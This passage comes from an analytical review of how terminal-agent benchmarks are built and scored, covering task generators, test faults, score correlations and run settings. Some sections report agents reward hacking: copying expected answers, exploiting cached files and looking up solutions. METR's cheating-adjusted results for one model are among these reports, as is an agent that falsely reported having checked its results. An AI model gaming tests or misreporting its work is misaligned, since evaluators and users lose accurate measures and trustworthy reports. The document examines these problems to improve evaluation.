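At the last stage, OpenAI's model o3 attempts each task 16 times. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one attempt passes, which removes about half of the tasks. The remaining 3,255 mostly involve files, logs and data processing, as our log task does.

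The last stage shows that the tests accept at least one answer, but not that the answer is right. It also limits difficulty, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, because it discards every task that o3 could not solve. They report that o3 solved roughly half the surviving tasks on all 16 attempts. The Terminal-Bench team removes tasks from its benchmark when they are almost that easy.

#### CLI-Gym

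Lin and colleagues take the opposite approach and make tasks by breaking working software. They start with 29 Python projects, each installed in a container where all the project's own tests pass. A language model looks at a sample of these tests and writes instructions for making some of them fail. An agent then spends about 15 minutes damaging the container.

If no test fails afterwards, the pipeline discards the attempt. Otherwise, a later agent must make the failing tests pass. The tests that still pass stay in the suite to catch repairs that break something else. The first agent records the damage as a list of commands, so anyone can recreate the broken container. Finally, a model describes the fault as a user might report it, with or without a hint.

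In one example, the agent overwrote part of two shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs use. This broke the data-analysis package pandas and some basic Linux commands. Reading the Python code would not reveal the cause, so an agent has to examine the underlying system.

Of 4,066 such instructions, 1,655 led to a task. Lin and colleagues' method has two advantages over Endless Terminals. Programmers wrote the tests for their own use, so no model has to invent them. An agent can also create a fault that it could not repair, so its ability does not cap the tasks' difficulty in the same way.

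However, the method produces only repair tasks, and Lin and colleagues showed working repairs for few of them. Strong models produced 417 successful runs, so at least three quarters of the tasks had no successful run. The original container proves that a healthy state exists, but the broken one may lack something an agent needs to restore it, or the fault report may be too vague.

Lin and colleagues then discarded 126 of the 417 successful runs, some because they took fewer than 20 steps and others because they exploited leftovers such as cached copies of the original files. This kept those runs out of the training data, but the shortcuts are still in the tasks, so anyone who used CLI-Gym as a benchmark would give agents credit for using them.

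#### Other generators

Several newer pipelines address particular weaknesses. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) assigns the container, solution and tests to separate agents, which share a record to keep the parts consistent. *SETA* (2026) presents over 4,500 tasks and a method for adjusting the difficulty of new ones. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) replays recorded agent runs to rebuild their containers, then creates new tasks inside them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) focuses on longer tasks that require an agent to explore, change its strategy and check its work.

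Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *TermiGen* that developers often train small models to imitate runs by expert models, but these runs rarely contain the simple mistakes that small models make.

### Why generated tasks are weak tests

A faulty task does limited harm in training. If one task in ten rewards the wrong answer, the model can still learn something useful from the other nine. In a benchmark, the same fault changes the score, and readers can't tell by how much.

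In Endless Terminals and CLI-Gym, nobody checks whether each instruction agrees with its tests. The pipelines also accept tasks without any attempt to cheat on them or any check that the tests reject deliberately wrong solutions. These checks matter most when a model writes the tests, and Lu and colleagues found that the first versions of their model-written tests rejected most correct solutions. Some generators do more. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes an agent that revises each task using human-written rules and looks for possible shortcuts.

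Human review doesn't guarantee sound tasks either, since thousands of runs and many users exposed faults in nearly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Automatically generated collections may well be worse, but they haven't had a comparable audit.

### Design and generation compared

Automatic generation is far cheaper per task than expert design. Lin and colleagues used 2.3 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to generate 1,655 tasks, with no human labour on individual tasks. More than 100 contributors and reviewers produced the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0. This saving matters less for a benchmark, because experts write the tasks once but developers run them on every model they test. Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost three times as many as Lin and colleagues used to generate their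 whole collection.

Experts can also control difficulty better at the top of the range, because they can set a problem that no current model can solve and supply the answer. Generators are better at producing many tasks near the limit of a particular model's ability. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) reviews methods that adjust the tasks as the model improves, which suits training. A benchmark needs a fixed set of tasks so that different models can be compared.

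The two approaches limit coverage in different ways. A generator can produce endless variations, but only within a narrow range. After training on CLI-Gym's runs, a model improved by more than 20 points in several of Terminal-Bench's categories, including security and debugging, but games and scientific computing remained difficult. Experts cover a much wider range of tasks, and agents in version 3.0 have to produce mechanical designs, music scores, chip designs and formal proofs, among other things. But the selection depends on who contributes. Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, supplied more tasks than any other organisation, most of them scientific. Chu and colleagues object that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' actual work, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well an agent handles routine jobs.

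#### Whether agents have seen similar tasks

Designed tasks are usually public, and so are some of their solutions. Terminal-Bench's tasks carry a marker string, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes as a request to keep the tasks out of training data, but developers can ignore it. Agents can also look up answers during a test, and after several did so, the Terminal-Bench team began scoring such runs zero.

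Developers can fit an agent to the benchmark without training on it. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* describes tuning an agent on 36 tasks from version 2.0 and testing it on the other 53. Keeping the two sets separate is good practice, because a score from an agent tuned and tested on all 89 tasks is much weaker evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

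Generating new tasks after a model's release can avoid testing it on exact copies of its training tasks. Avoiding similar tasks is harder, because AI companies train models on the output of similar generators. Z.ai's pipeline, for example, has produced thousands of training tasks in Harbor's format, which Terminal-Bench also uses.

Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity with the type of task can greatly affect a model's score. After they trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on their generated tasks, its pass rate rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on unseen tasks from the same generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is partly because Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much too hard for a model of that size, but someone who saw only the first result would still have greatly overestimated the improvement. A high score on generated tasks therefore means little unless the evaluator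 knows what the model trained on.

### Work that nobody records

The best argument for expert design is that it can test rare, difficult and valuable work. Recordings and agent logs seldom capture such work, because it is often confidential and because these sources over-represent successes. A generator that relies on a model to solve its tasks can only keep tasks that the model can solve.

An expert can also build a task around a mistake that others in the field would recognise. In an early Terminal-Bench task by Jan-Lucas Uslu, the agent has to fit two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of the light that a material scatters. The file gives wavelengths in nanometres, but researchers usually state the peaks' positions in wavenumbers. The Terminal-Bench launch page describes an agent that looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumber values without converting units. It obtained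 peaks with negative heights, a problem a scientist would probably have noticed at once, but reported that it had checked the results.

Romero Calvo, He and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0*, saw agents make similar errors on the tasks that Scale AI contributed. Agents carried out a method well but often chose the wrong one. Some worked out the correct, more complicated answer and then reasoned their way to a simpler one that fitted the data slightly worse. Scale AI has an interest in showing that expert-written tasks are valuable, but its observations agree with the Raman example.

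Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a collection of 70 research tasks that specialists wrote and reviewed, also suggests that plenty of such work is left to test. The second-best score in its engineering section was 14.8%, according to Terminal-Bench's results.

Designed tasks still need an answer that a program can check, which excludes much expert work. Bercovich would prefer task authors to draw on problems they have had to solve, and suggests that anyone who spends a few hours on a problem at work could turn it into a task. That would bring designed tasks closer to real work, but contributors would still choose them for their difficulty, so a score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 does not measure the share of a job that an agent can do.

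## Whether recorded and designed tasks rank agents alike

In spring 2026, Chu and colleagues compared eight models' scores on TerminalWorld-Verified, whose tasks are derived from recordings, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks are designed. They found only a weak relationship and concluded that TerminalWorld measures a distinct ability. That may be right, but eight models are too few to show it, and their method of comparison could have weakened the relationship even if both benchmarks measured the same thing.

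### The comparison

Chu and colleagues ran every model on TerminalWorld-Verified under Terminus 2, with one counted attempt per task. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 they used the official scores, which the models' developers had reported themselves. The table adds scores from a third source, Vals AI (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran all eight under Terminus 2. (It lists "DeepSeek V4", presumably the Pro version.)

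| Model | TerminalWorld-Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0, official | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% | 66.7% | 57.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 57.0% | 63.5% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 54.0% | 65.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.5% | 82.7% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 67.9% | 56.2% |
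| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 47.2% |

GPT-5.5 leads the official Terminal-Bench scores by 13 points but ranks sixth on TerminalWorld, while GLM 5.1 rises from seventh to third. The Pearson correlation between the first two columns is 0.20. This measure is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Chu and colleagues attribute this to recorded tasks needing specialised tools that Terminal-Bench seldom requires. TerminalWorld's reference solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which don't appear in Terminal-Bench. In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never used a specialised tool that the reference solution had used. One task involved a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. The agent spent 56 steps assembling the file's binary structure by hand and never tried the two DjVu programs already installed in the container.

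The DjVu case is convincing, but the 55.3% is hard to interpret because Chu and colleagues don't give the same figure for successful runs. If about half of those runs also lacked a specialised tool, its absence would explain little about why the others failed. Successful agents do often skip the reference solution's tools. In a task about recovering passwords from captured network traffic, the reference solution used ettercap, while agents passed with tshark and some Python.

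Scores also varied by type of task. On the 179 tasks where the harness worked for every model, the average pass rate was 87.5% for setting up environments and 78.1% for building and testing software. It was 39.3% for debugging and testing, 39.1% for scripting and automation, and 28.1% for performance optimisation. Chu and colleagues attribute the low scores to gaps in the models' ability to use tools.

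Some of these categories are very small. The full benchmark has only 14 performance tasks, so the 28.1% is based on at most that many. Claude Opus 4.7's 83.3% on cloud infrastructure is five tasks out of six. Kimi K2.6 beat it on scripting by 46.9% to 37.5%, a difference of only three tasks out of 32 (15 versus 12).

### How much eight models can show

Fisher's method gives a rough range for the correlation that a much larger set of similar models would show. It converts the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose error is approximately normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the ends back. With *n* = 8 models:

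```
z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.20 / 0.80) = 0.203
standard error = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √5 = 0.447
0.203 ± 1.96 × 0.447 = −0.674 to 1.079
converted back to r: −0.59 to 0.79
```

So the data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a fairly strong negative one. The method also assumes that the models are independent draws from a population with roughly normal scores, and that assumption is doubtful here.

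Single models have a large effect on the result. Without GPT-5.5 the correlation is 0.57, and without MiniMax M2.7 it is −0.18.

#### Different settings

The official Terminal-Bench scores come from different scaffolds and levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% with Codex CLI at extra-high effort, but it ran on TerminalWorld with Terminus 2 at medium effort. DeepSeek used its own agent for its official score, and MiniMax used Claude Code. Only four of the eight models had the same scaffold and nominal effort on both benchmarks.

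Vals AI's scores show how much this could matter. They correlate at 0.86 with the official scores for the same models on the same benchmark. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview's two scores differ by almost 14 points, even though both runs used the Terminus 2 agent.

If Vals AI's Terminal-Bench scores replace the official ones, the correlation with TerminalWorld rises from 0.20 to 0.46. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, which Vals AI ran on seven of the models, it is 0.44. These estimates are better because they hold the scaffold fixed, though effort may still differ. They are almost as imprecise as the 0.20, with an interval of about −0.36 to 0.88 for the 0.46. The paper's description of "only a weak correlation" in its abstract therefore depends partly on whose Terminal-Bench scores are used.

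#### Sampling error

A score of 62.5% on 200 tasks has a standard error of √(0.625 × 0.375 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Only 13.5 points separate the best and worst models on TerminalWorld, and only eight tasks separate second place from sixth.

Some of this error cancels when we compare the models, because they attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard set lowers every model's score. But luck in individual attempts doesn't cancel, and it can be considerable. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports results on 100 office-style tasks based on patterns in real requests to agents. GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. Some of that variation may come from the model that graded the work. On a 66-task version of Terminal-Bench,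 *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that 68 of 180 recorded passes changed band over five runs.

Errors of this size pull a correlation towards zero. The eight TerminalWorld scores have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, not much more than the standard error of each score. Even if the models' true abilities on the two benchmarks were perfectly correlated, their scores would correlate at only about 0.6 if none of the error cancelled, or about 0.8 if half of the error variance did. Errors in the Terminal-Bench scores would lower this further.

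The harness failed before the agent could start on 5 to 11 tasks per model, and the headline scores count these as the model's failures. GPT-5.5 lost the most tasks this way. Excluding these tasks raises the original correlation from 0.20 to 0.28.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

The benchmarks may test different skills, the recorded tasks may have faulty tests or missing requirements, or the difference may be noise. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

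| Explanation | With more models and attempts | After repairing faulty tasks | On reading the failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different skills | The correlation stays low | It stays low | Agents fail for want of tools or methods that Terminal-Bench seldom needs |
| Faulty recorded tasks | It stays low | It rises | Tests have rejected correct work, or required something the instruction left out |
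| Noise | It rises | It changes little | Models often fail tasks that they pass on another attempt |

#### Different skills

Benchmarks that test different skills tend to rank models differently. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, found rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.67 with three benchmarks of more general abilities. One of its categories had a correlation of 0.895 with a benchmark of the same skill, across 12 models. Coding benchmarks also rank some models differently. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), Kimi K2 ranked fourth of ten on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A correlation of around 0.46 between TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench would not be unusual for two benchmarks that only partly overlap.

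The best evidence for a real difference is the reversal between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the benchmark's team ran both under Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 leads 78.2% to 66.1%. On TerminalWorld it trails by nine points. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a 21-point swing. But GPT-5.5 ran on TerminalWorld at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.7 at high, because Chu and colleagues used each provider's default. Rerunning GPT-5.5 at higher effort would be an easy way to test whether this explains the reversal. Changing the scaffold didn't help, as GPT-5.5 scored 48.5% under Codex CLI, or 56.1% excluding harness failures.

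#### Faulty recorded tasks

Models wrote TerminalWorld's tests, as they did CropChat's, so some tests may reject correct work. The manual review of the Verified subset should have removed many of these faulty tests, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a similar review, and the audit still found 16 tasks whose tests did not match their instructions.

Some Verified tasks look questionable. In one example on the TerminalWorld website, the agent must download James Joyce's *Ulysses* from Project Gutenberg and analyse its word patterns. Without a network connection, an agent can do this only if the container supplies a local copy at that address.

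Many failed runs followed a reasonable plan but got a detail wrong. The agent could have made a mistake, or it could have done good work and missed a requirement that the instruction didn't state. Only someone comparing the instruction with the agent's work could tell which.

An impossible task lowers every model's score equally, so it can't reorder them. Faults change the ranking only if they affect some models more than others. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 barely changed the order of the agents. *Benchmarks as Software* gives a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979 for the correlation between the rankings before and after the repairs. This makes it less likely that faults alone could reduce a strong correlation to 0.20.

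But the 19 agents in that study covered a wide range of ability, and some still moved by up to three places. A change of 12 points, the largest in that study, could move a model from near the bottom to near the top of a group as closely matched as the eight on TerminalWorld. A few faulty tasks might be enough to cause such a shift, since five of the 28 repaired tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates.

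#### Noise

Noise and mismatched settings are enough to explain a correlation of 0.20, even if every model were equally good at both kinds of task. But the tasks cover visibly different work, so some models are probably better at one kind than the other, and the true correlation is probably positive and moderate. Showing that designed benchmarks reveal little about how well agents do work like TerminalWorld's would take much stronger evidence.

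Most models score lower on TerminalWorld, but this doesn't establish Chu and colleagues' claim that expert-curated scores "can overestimate competence in authentic terminal environments". The Verified subset favours harder tasks, and a difference in average difficulty doesn't show that either benchmark overestimates competence.

### What would settle it

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison or published TerminalWorld scores for newer models. The project's leaderboard, dated 21 May 2026, and the revised paper of November 2026 both list the same eight models.

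Chu and colleagues could use their existing results to check how much of the disagreement is noise. They could split the 200 tasks randomly into two halves, rank the models on each, and repeat this many times. If the halves disagree about as much as TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench do, noise alone could explain the difference. Agent benchmarks can often rank agents more consistently than that. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) predicted full rankings from selected tasks, and in one test the average rank correlation was 0.91 across eight benchmarks. Two halves should agree somewhat less, because they share no tasks.

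A new study would need many more models, all run with the same scaffold and comparable effort, and several attempts at each task. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.17 to 0.52, which would rule out strong agreement. Chu and colleagues' eight runs under Terminus 2 cost about $306 in total, so one attempt at each task by 30 models would cost roughly $1,150 at the same average price. Vals AI has already run 67 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under that scaffold, though some of the older ones may no longer be available.

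Vals AI's scores run from 2% to 73%, a range so wide that almost any two benchmarks would rank the weakest models below the strongest. The study should therefore also report the correlation among models of similar ability, since those are the ones people have to choose between. For current models, Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be a better comparison than 2.0 or 2.1, which are now too easy.

To distinguish missing skills from faulty tasks, experts would have to read a random sample of failed runs without knowing which model produced them. The eight models' runs under Terminus 2 include 659 failures, and a sample of 100 would estimate the share caused by faulty tasks to within about 10 percentage points. The experts should also read some successful runs, because a lenient test can distort a ranking too. Automated reviewers could help choose what to read but couldn't replace the experts. In *Benchmarks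 as Software*, the maintainers eventually repaired only 57.1% of the tasks that the automated audit flagged, and the audit missed 28.6% of the tasks they repaired.

If the correlation remained low after all this, an evaluator would need a third measure, such as users' ratings of the same models' work, to decide which benchmark to trust for a particular use. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared gains on coding benchmarks with changes in such ratings across types of task. The correlation between the two was 0.66 when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but −0.11 between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

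## Running the agents and scoring the results

Some of the disagreement between TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench may come from how researchers ran the agents. An evaluator has to choose a scaffold, a level of reasoning effort, limits on time, tokens, memory and processors, whether the agent can use the network, and how many times it attempts each task. Most of these choices can change a score by a few points, and some by 20 or more. The evaluator must then decide how to count runs that crash and runs that pass by cheating.

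### Scaffold

Evidence on how much the scaffold affects scores is mixed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Codex CLI than with Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. But on the official leaderboard for the same version, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% with Claude Code and 66.1% with Terminus 2, each ±2.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores with Gemini CLI and Terminus 2 differ by less than half a point. Because the scaffold can affect the score, the research group Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by pair of model and scaffold.

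In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether its simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It usually uses ReAct, a basic loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result, or Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. METR reran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, then recalculated each time horizon on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

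Speed may explain why the results differ. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that when agents had up to 32 times the standard time, most of GPT-5.4's 20-point gap disappeared and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly been faster, which raised its score under the standard time limit. METR's agents had generous limits, so speed probably mattered less.

An evaluator who tries several scaffolds on the full benchmark and reports the best result will overstate the agent's ability, because part of the best scaffold's advantage is luck. METR avoids this by choosing the scaffold on a small development set of tasks and then running the agent on a separate, larger test set.

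### Runs that fail before the agent starts

A scaffold can also lower a score by failing to start. Chu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the 200 tasks of TerminalWorld-Verified with four scaffolds. "Harness errors" in the table are runs that failed before the agent could attempt the task.

| Scaffold | Passes | Harness errors | Pass rate, all 200 tasks | Pass rate without errors | Total cost |
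|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 125 | 7 | 62.5% | 64.8% | $63 |
| Claude Code | 116 | 9 | 58.0% | 60.7% | $105 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 104 | 26 | 52.0% | 59.8% | $57 |
| OpenHands | 90 | 43 | 45.0% | 57.3% | $371 |

For the first and last scaffolds, the arithmetic is:

```
Terminus 2:  125 / 200 = 62.5%    125 / (200 − 7)  = 125 / 193 = 64.8%
OpenHands:    90 / 200 = 45.0%     90 / (200 − 43) =  90 / 157 = 57.3%
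```

Excluding the errors reduces the gap from 17.5 points to 7.4. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, 7.4 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could plausibly account for it. The difference in cost is much clearer, at about $4.12 per successful task for OpenHands and $0.51 for Terminus 2.

The 57.3% isn't simply the corrected score, though, because the missing tasks are not a random sample. Harbor runs Terminus 2 without installing anything in the container, but it has to install the other scaffolds there. Installation often fails on the benchmark's oldest systems, whose software repositories have closed, and Chu and colleagues call this the main cause of the extra errors. Excluding the errors therefore removes many tasks on old systems from OpenHands' score but leaves most of those tasks in Terminus 2's.

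The direction of the bias depends on how hard the missing tasks are. If we ignore Terminus 2's own seven errors and suppose it passed 35 of the 43 tasks that OpenHands couldn't start, it would have passed 90 of the other 157. OpenHands also passed 90 of those, so the whole 7.4-point gap would come from the choice of tasks. If Terminus 2 passed only 20 of the 43, it would have passed 105 of the 157, or 66.9%, and the true gap would be wider than 7.4 points. The fairest comparison uses only the tasks that both scaffolds started.

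Whether to count failed installations depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator comparing how well two scaffolds use a model should exclude them. Someone choosing a scaffold for a company with many old servers should count them, because the scaffold would fail to install there too.

Chu and colleagues fixed some installation scripts and reran the tasks that had ended in errors. Rerunning a task is fair if the agent never started it. Rerunning tasks that the agent attempted and failed would give it extra chances and raise its score.

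### Reasoning effort

Higher reasoning effort should help on hard problems but uses more time and tokens. Under a tight time limit, an agent could do worse at high effort because it runs out of time. Running every model at its provider's default, as on TerminalWorld, doesn't put them all at the same effort level.

A related setting caps how much the model can write in one reply. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and some of its runs failed because a reply exceeded the cap. An option that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens was off, and according to Terminal-Bench, turning it on might have helped. The score alone does not distinguish these failures from those caused by a lack of ability.

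### Time and token limits

*Benchmarks as Software* reports that over half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the standard limits ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, though the two scaffolds ran different models. The harness still tests whatever a timed-out agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of timed-out runs passed. Some of these agents had presumably finished the task and were still checking their work.

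With much longer time limits, most models rarely timed out, and their remaining failures were tasks they couldn't do in any of the tested setups. Small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks but levelled off well below the best models. Scores under a short limit therefore depend on both speed and ability. That is reasonable if users will be waiting for the answer, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the agent can do overnight.

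Every agent in a comparison needs the same time limit. In 2025, the entrant OB-1 reached the top of the original leaderboard with altered limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), it resubmitted with the correct limits and came first again. Terminal-Bench 4.0 mostly avoids the problem by allowing eight hours for every task.

Bercovich found that warning agents how much time they had left made them behave irrationally towards the end of a run. He suspects that a lot of useful information is lost when a run times out.

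An evaluator can check whether a token limit affects the results by raising it on some runs. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

### Memory and processors

The best measurements of memory and processor limits are in Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems.

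The cause was how strictly Anthropic's system enforced the limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling above which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specified, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

The engineers then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement to no ceiling. The table shows the three settings whose results Anthropic describes in most detail.

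| Memory and processor ceiling | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specified amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No ceiling | 0.5% | About 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the specified resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the pass rate rose faster than errors fell. Agents could install large packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory, so they solved tasks they couldn't solve before.

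In one task, bn-fit-modify, an agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a strict memory limit, the installation runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore changes which approach works, and could change which AI model scores higher.

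These crashes also show the danger of excluding every error from a score. A failed installation occurs before the agent does anything, but an agent can cause a memory crash itself. Most of the crashed runs would probably have failed anyway, so leaving them out would raise the pass rate. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of trials as infrastructure failures when it analysed how runs ended, and with a share that large, the definition of an error matters a great deal.

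The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its model servers were slower when busy, but did not measure this formally.

Anthropic advises benchmark makers to specify the guaranteed resources and the ceiling separately, and to set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also suggests doubting leaderboard differences of under 3 points unless the two setups match. This seems sensible, though 3 points isn't a safe threshold for every benchmark, since on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it is only two tasks. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for that version, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration.

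### Network access

An agent with a network connection can install software and read documentation, as people do. It can also find published solutions, and its results may change if a website or package changes. Without a connection, runs are easier to repeat, but an agent that would normally download the right tool has to use what is already in the container.

Anyone publishing a score should state exactly what the agent could access. Chu and colleagues disconnected their containers from the network to stop agents looking up answers. But they also installed scaffolds such as Claude Code inside the containers. Installing a scaffold requires downloads, and a scaffold running there has to contact its model. Presumably some connection was available, but they don't explain how it worked or what else an agent could have used it for.

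### Repeated attempts

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation over 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The scores still varied at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

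Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. METR uses six attempts and Terminal-Bench's leaderboard five, while Chu and colleagues counted one. With several attempts, there are three common ways to calculate a score. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks three times each:

| Task | Attempts | Average success | At least one pass | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count errors in logs | Pass, pass, pass | 100% | Yes | Yes |
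| Move a web server | Pass, pass, fail | 67% | Yes | No |
| Repair a database | Pass, fail, fail | 33% | Yes | No |
| Speed up a program | Fail, fail, fail | 0% | No | No |
| Score | 6 of 12 pass | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Researchers call the average pass@1, success at least once in *k* attempts pass@*k*, and success in all *k* attempts pass^*k*. The same twelve runs can therefore give a score of 25%, 50% or 75%. If an agent has the same chance *p* of passing each time and its attempts are independent, the second and third measures for a single task are:

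```
at least one pass in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k
k passes in k attempts          = p^k
```

These formulas apply to one task at a time. Putting the overall average of 50% into them gives 87.5% and 12.5% for three attempts, instead of the 75% and 25% in the table. The results differ because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are beyond it, so its successes are concentrated on the easy tasks.

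An evaluator who has run more than *k* attempts at a task can use all of them to estimate the results for *k* attempts. For example, if an agent passes three of five attempts, one of the ten possible pairs of attempts contains two failures and three contain two passes. The estimated chance is therefore 90% that at least one of two attempts passes and 30% that both pass.

The average is the best measure for most comparisons, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of attempts, *k*. Success at least once is useful when someone can easily recognise a good result, such as a program that runs faster and still passes its tests. Success every time matters more when the agent works unsupervised. An agent that renews a company's security certificates on two attempts out of three would need constant checking. The last two measures mean little without *k*, because the chance of succeeding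 at least once rises as *k* grows, while the chance of succeeding every time falls.

Running each task more times reduces the effect of luck on the score but can't make up for having few tasks. Five attempts at each of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks give 330 runs, but the score still depends on whether those 66 tasks happen to suit the model.

### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Under Terminal-Bench's all-or-nothing rule, the agent in the log task scored zero despite getting six of the seven counts right. This strictness seems reasonable because a person who needed the counts would have had no sign of which one was wrong.

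How much partial credit this agent would get depends on how the author divides the task. One point per correct count gives 6 out of 7, or 86%. One point for each of the three tests (the file exists, it has the right form, the counts are correct) gives 67%. An agent that did no counting and wrote zero for every count would also get 67% under the second scheme.

All-or-nothing scoring becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If a task has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). An agent that nearly finishes a day's work scores zero, the same as an agent that never starts. Bercovich suggests giving letter grades instead, which would show how the quality of the work improves with more time.

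A single bad test can also make an agent fail an entire task. Agents passed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 task polyglot-c-py on 5% of attempts before the maintainers repaired its tests, and on 80% afterward. Partial credit would have reduced the effect of the fault, but it would also have made the fault harder to notice.

All-or-nothing scoring is a good default for a benchmark that ranks agents because it is simple and hard to dispute. On long tasks, it also helps to record which tests each run passed and report that separately.

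### Passes that should not count

Some runs pass without completing the task, and sometimes the cause is a faulty test rather than improper behavior by the agent. In Terminal-Bench 2.0's overfull-hbox task, a broken container left the tests without the correct answer for comparison, so they accepted wrong output. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Reward hacking means satisfying the test suite without doing what the task asks, for example by finding the expected answer and copying it. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. By default, METR counts a run that passed by reward hacking as a failure. In its comparison of scaffolds, METR also rescored runs in which the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

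The treatment of cheating can matter more than any of the other choices. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
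| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

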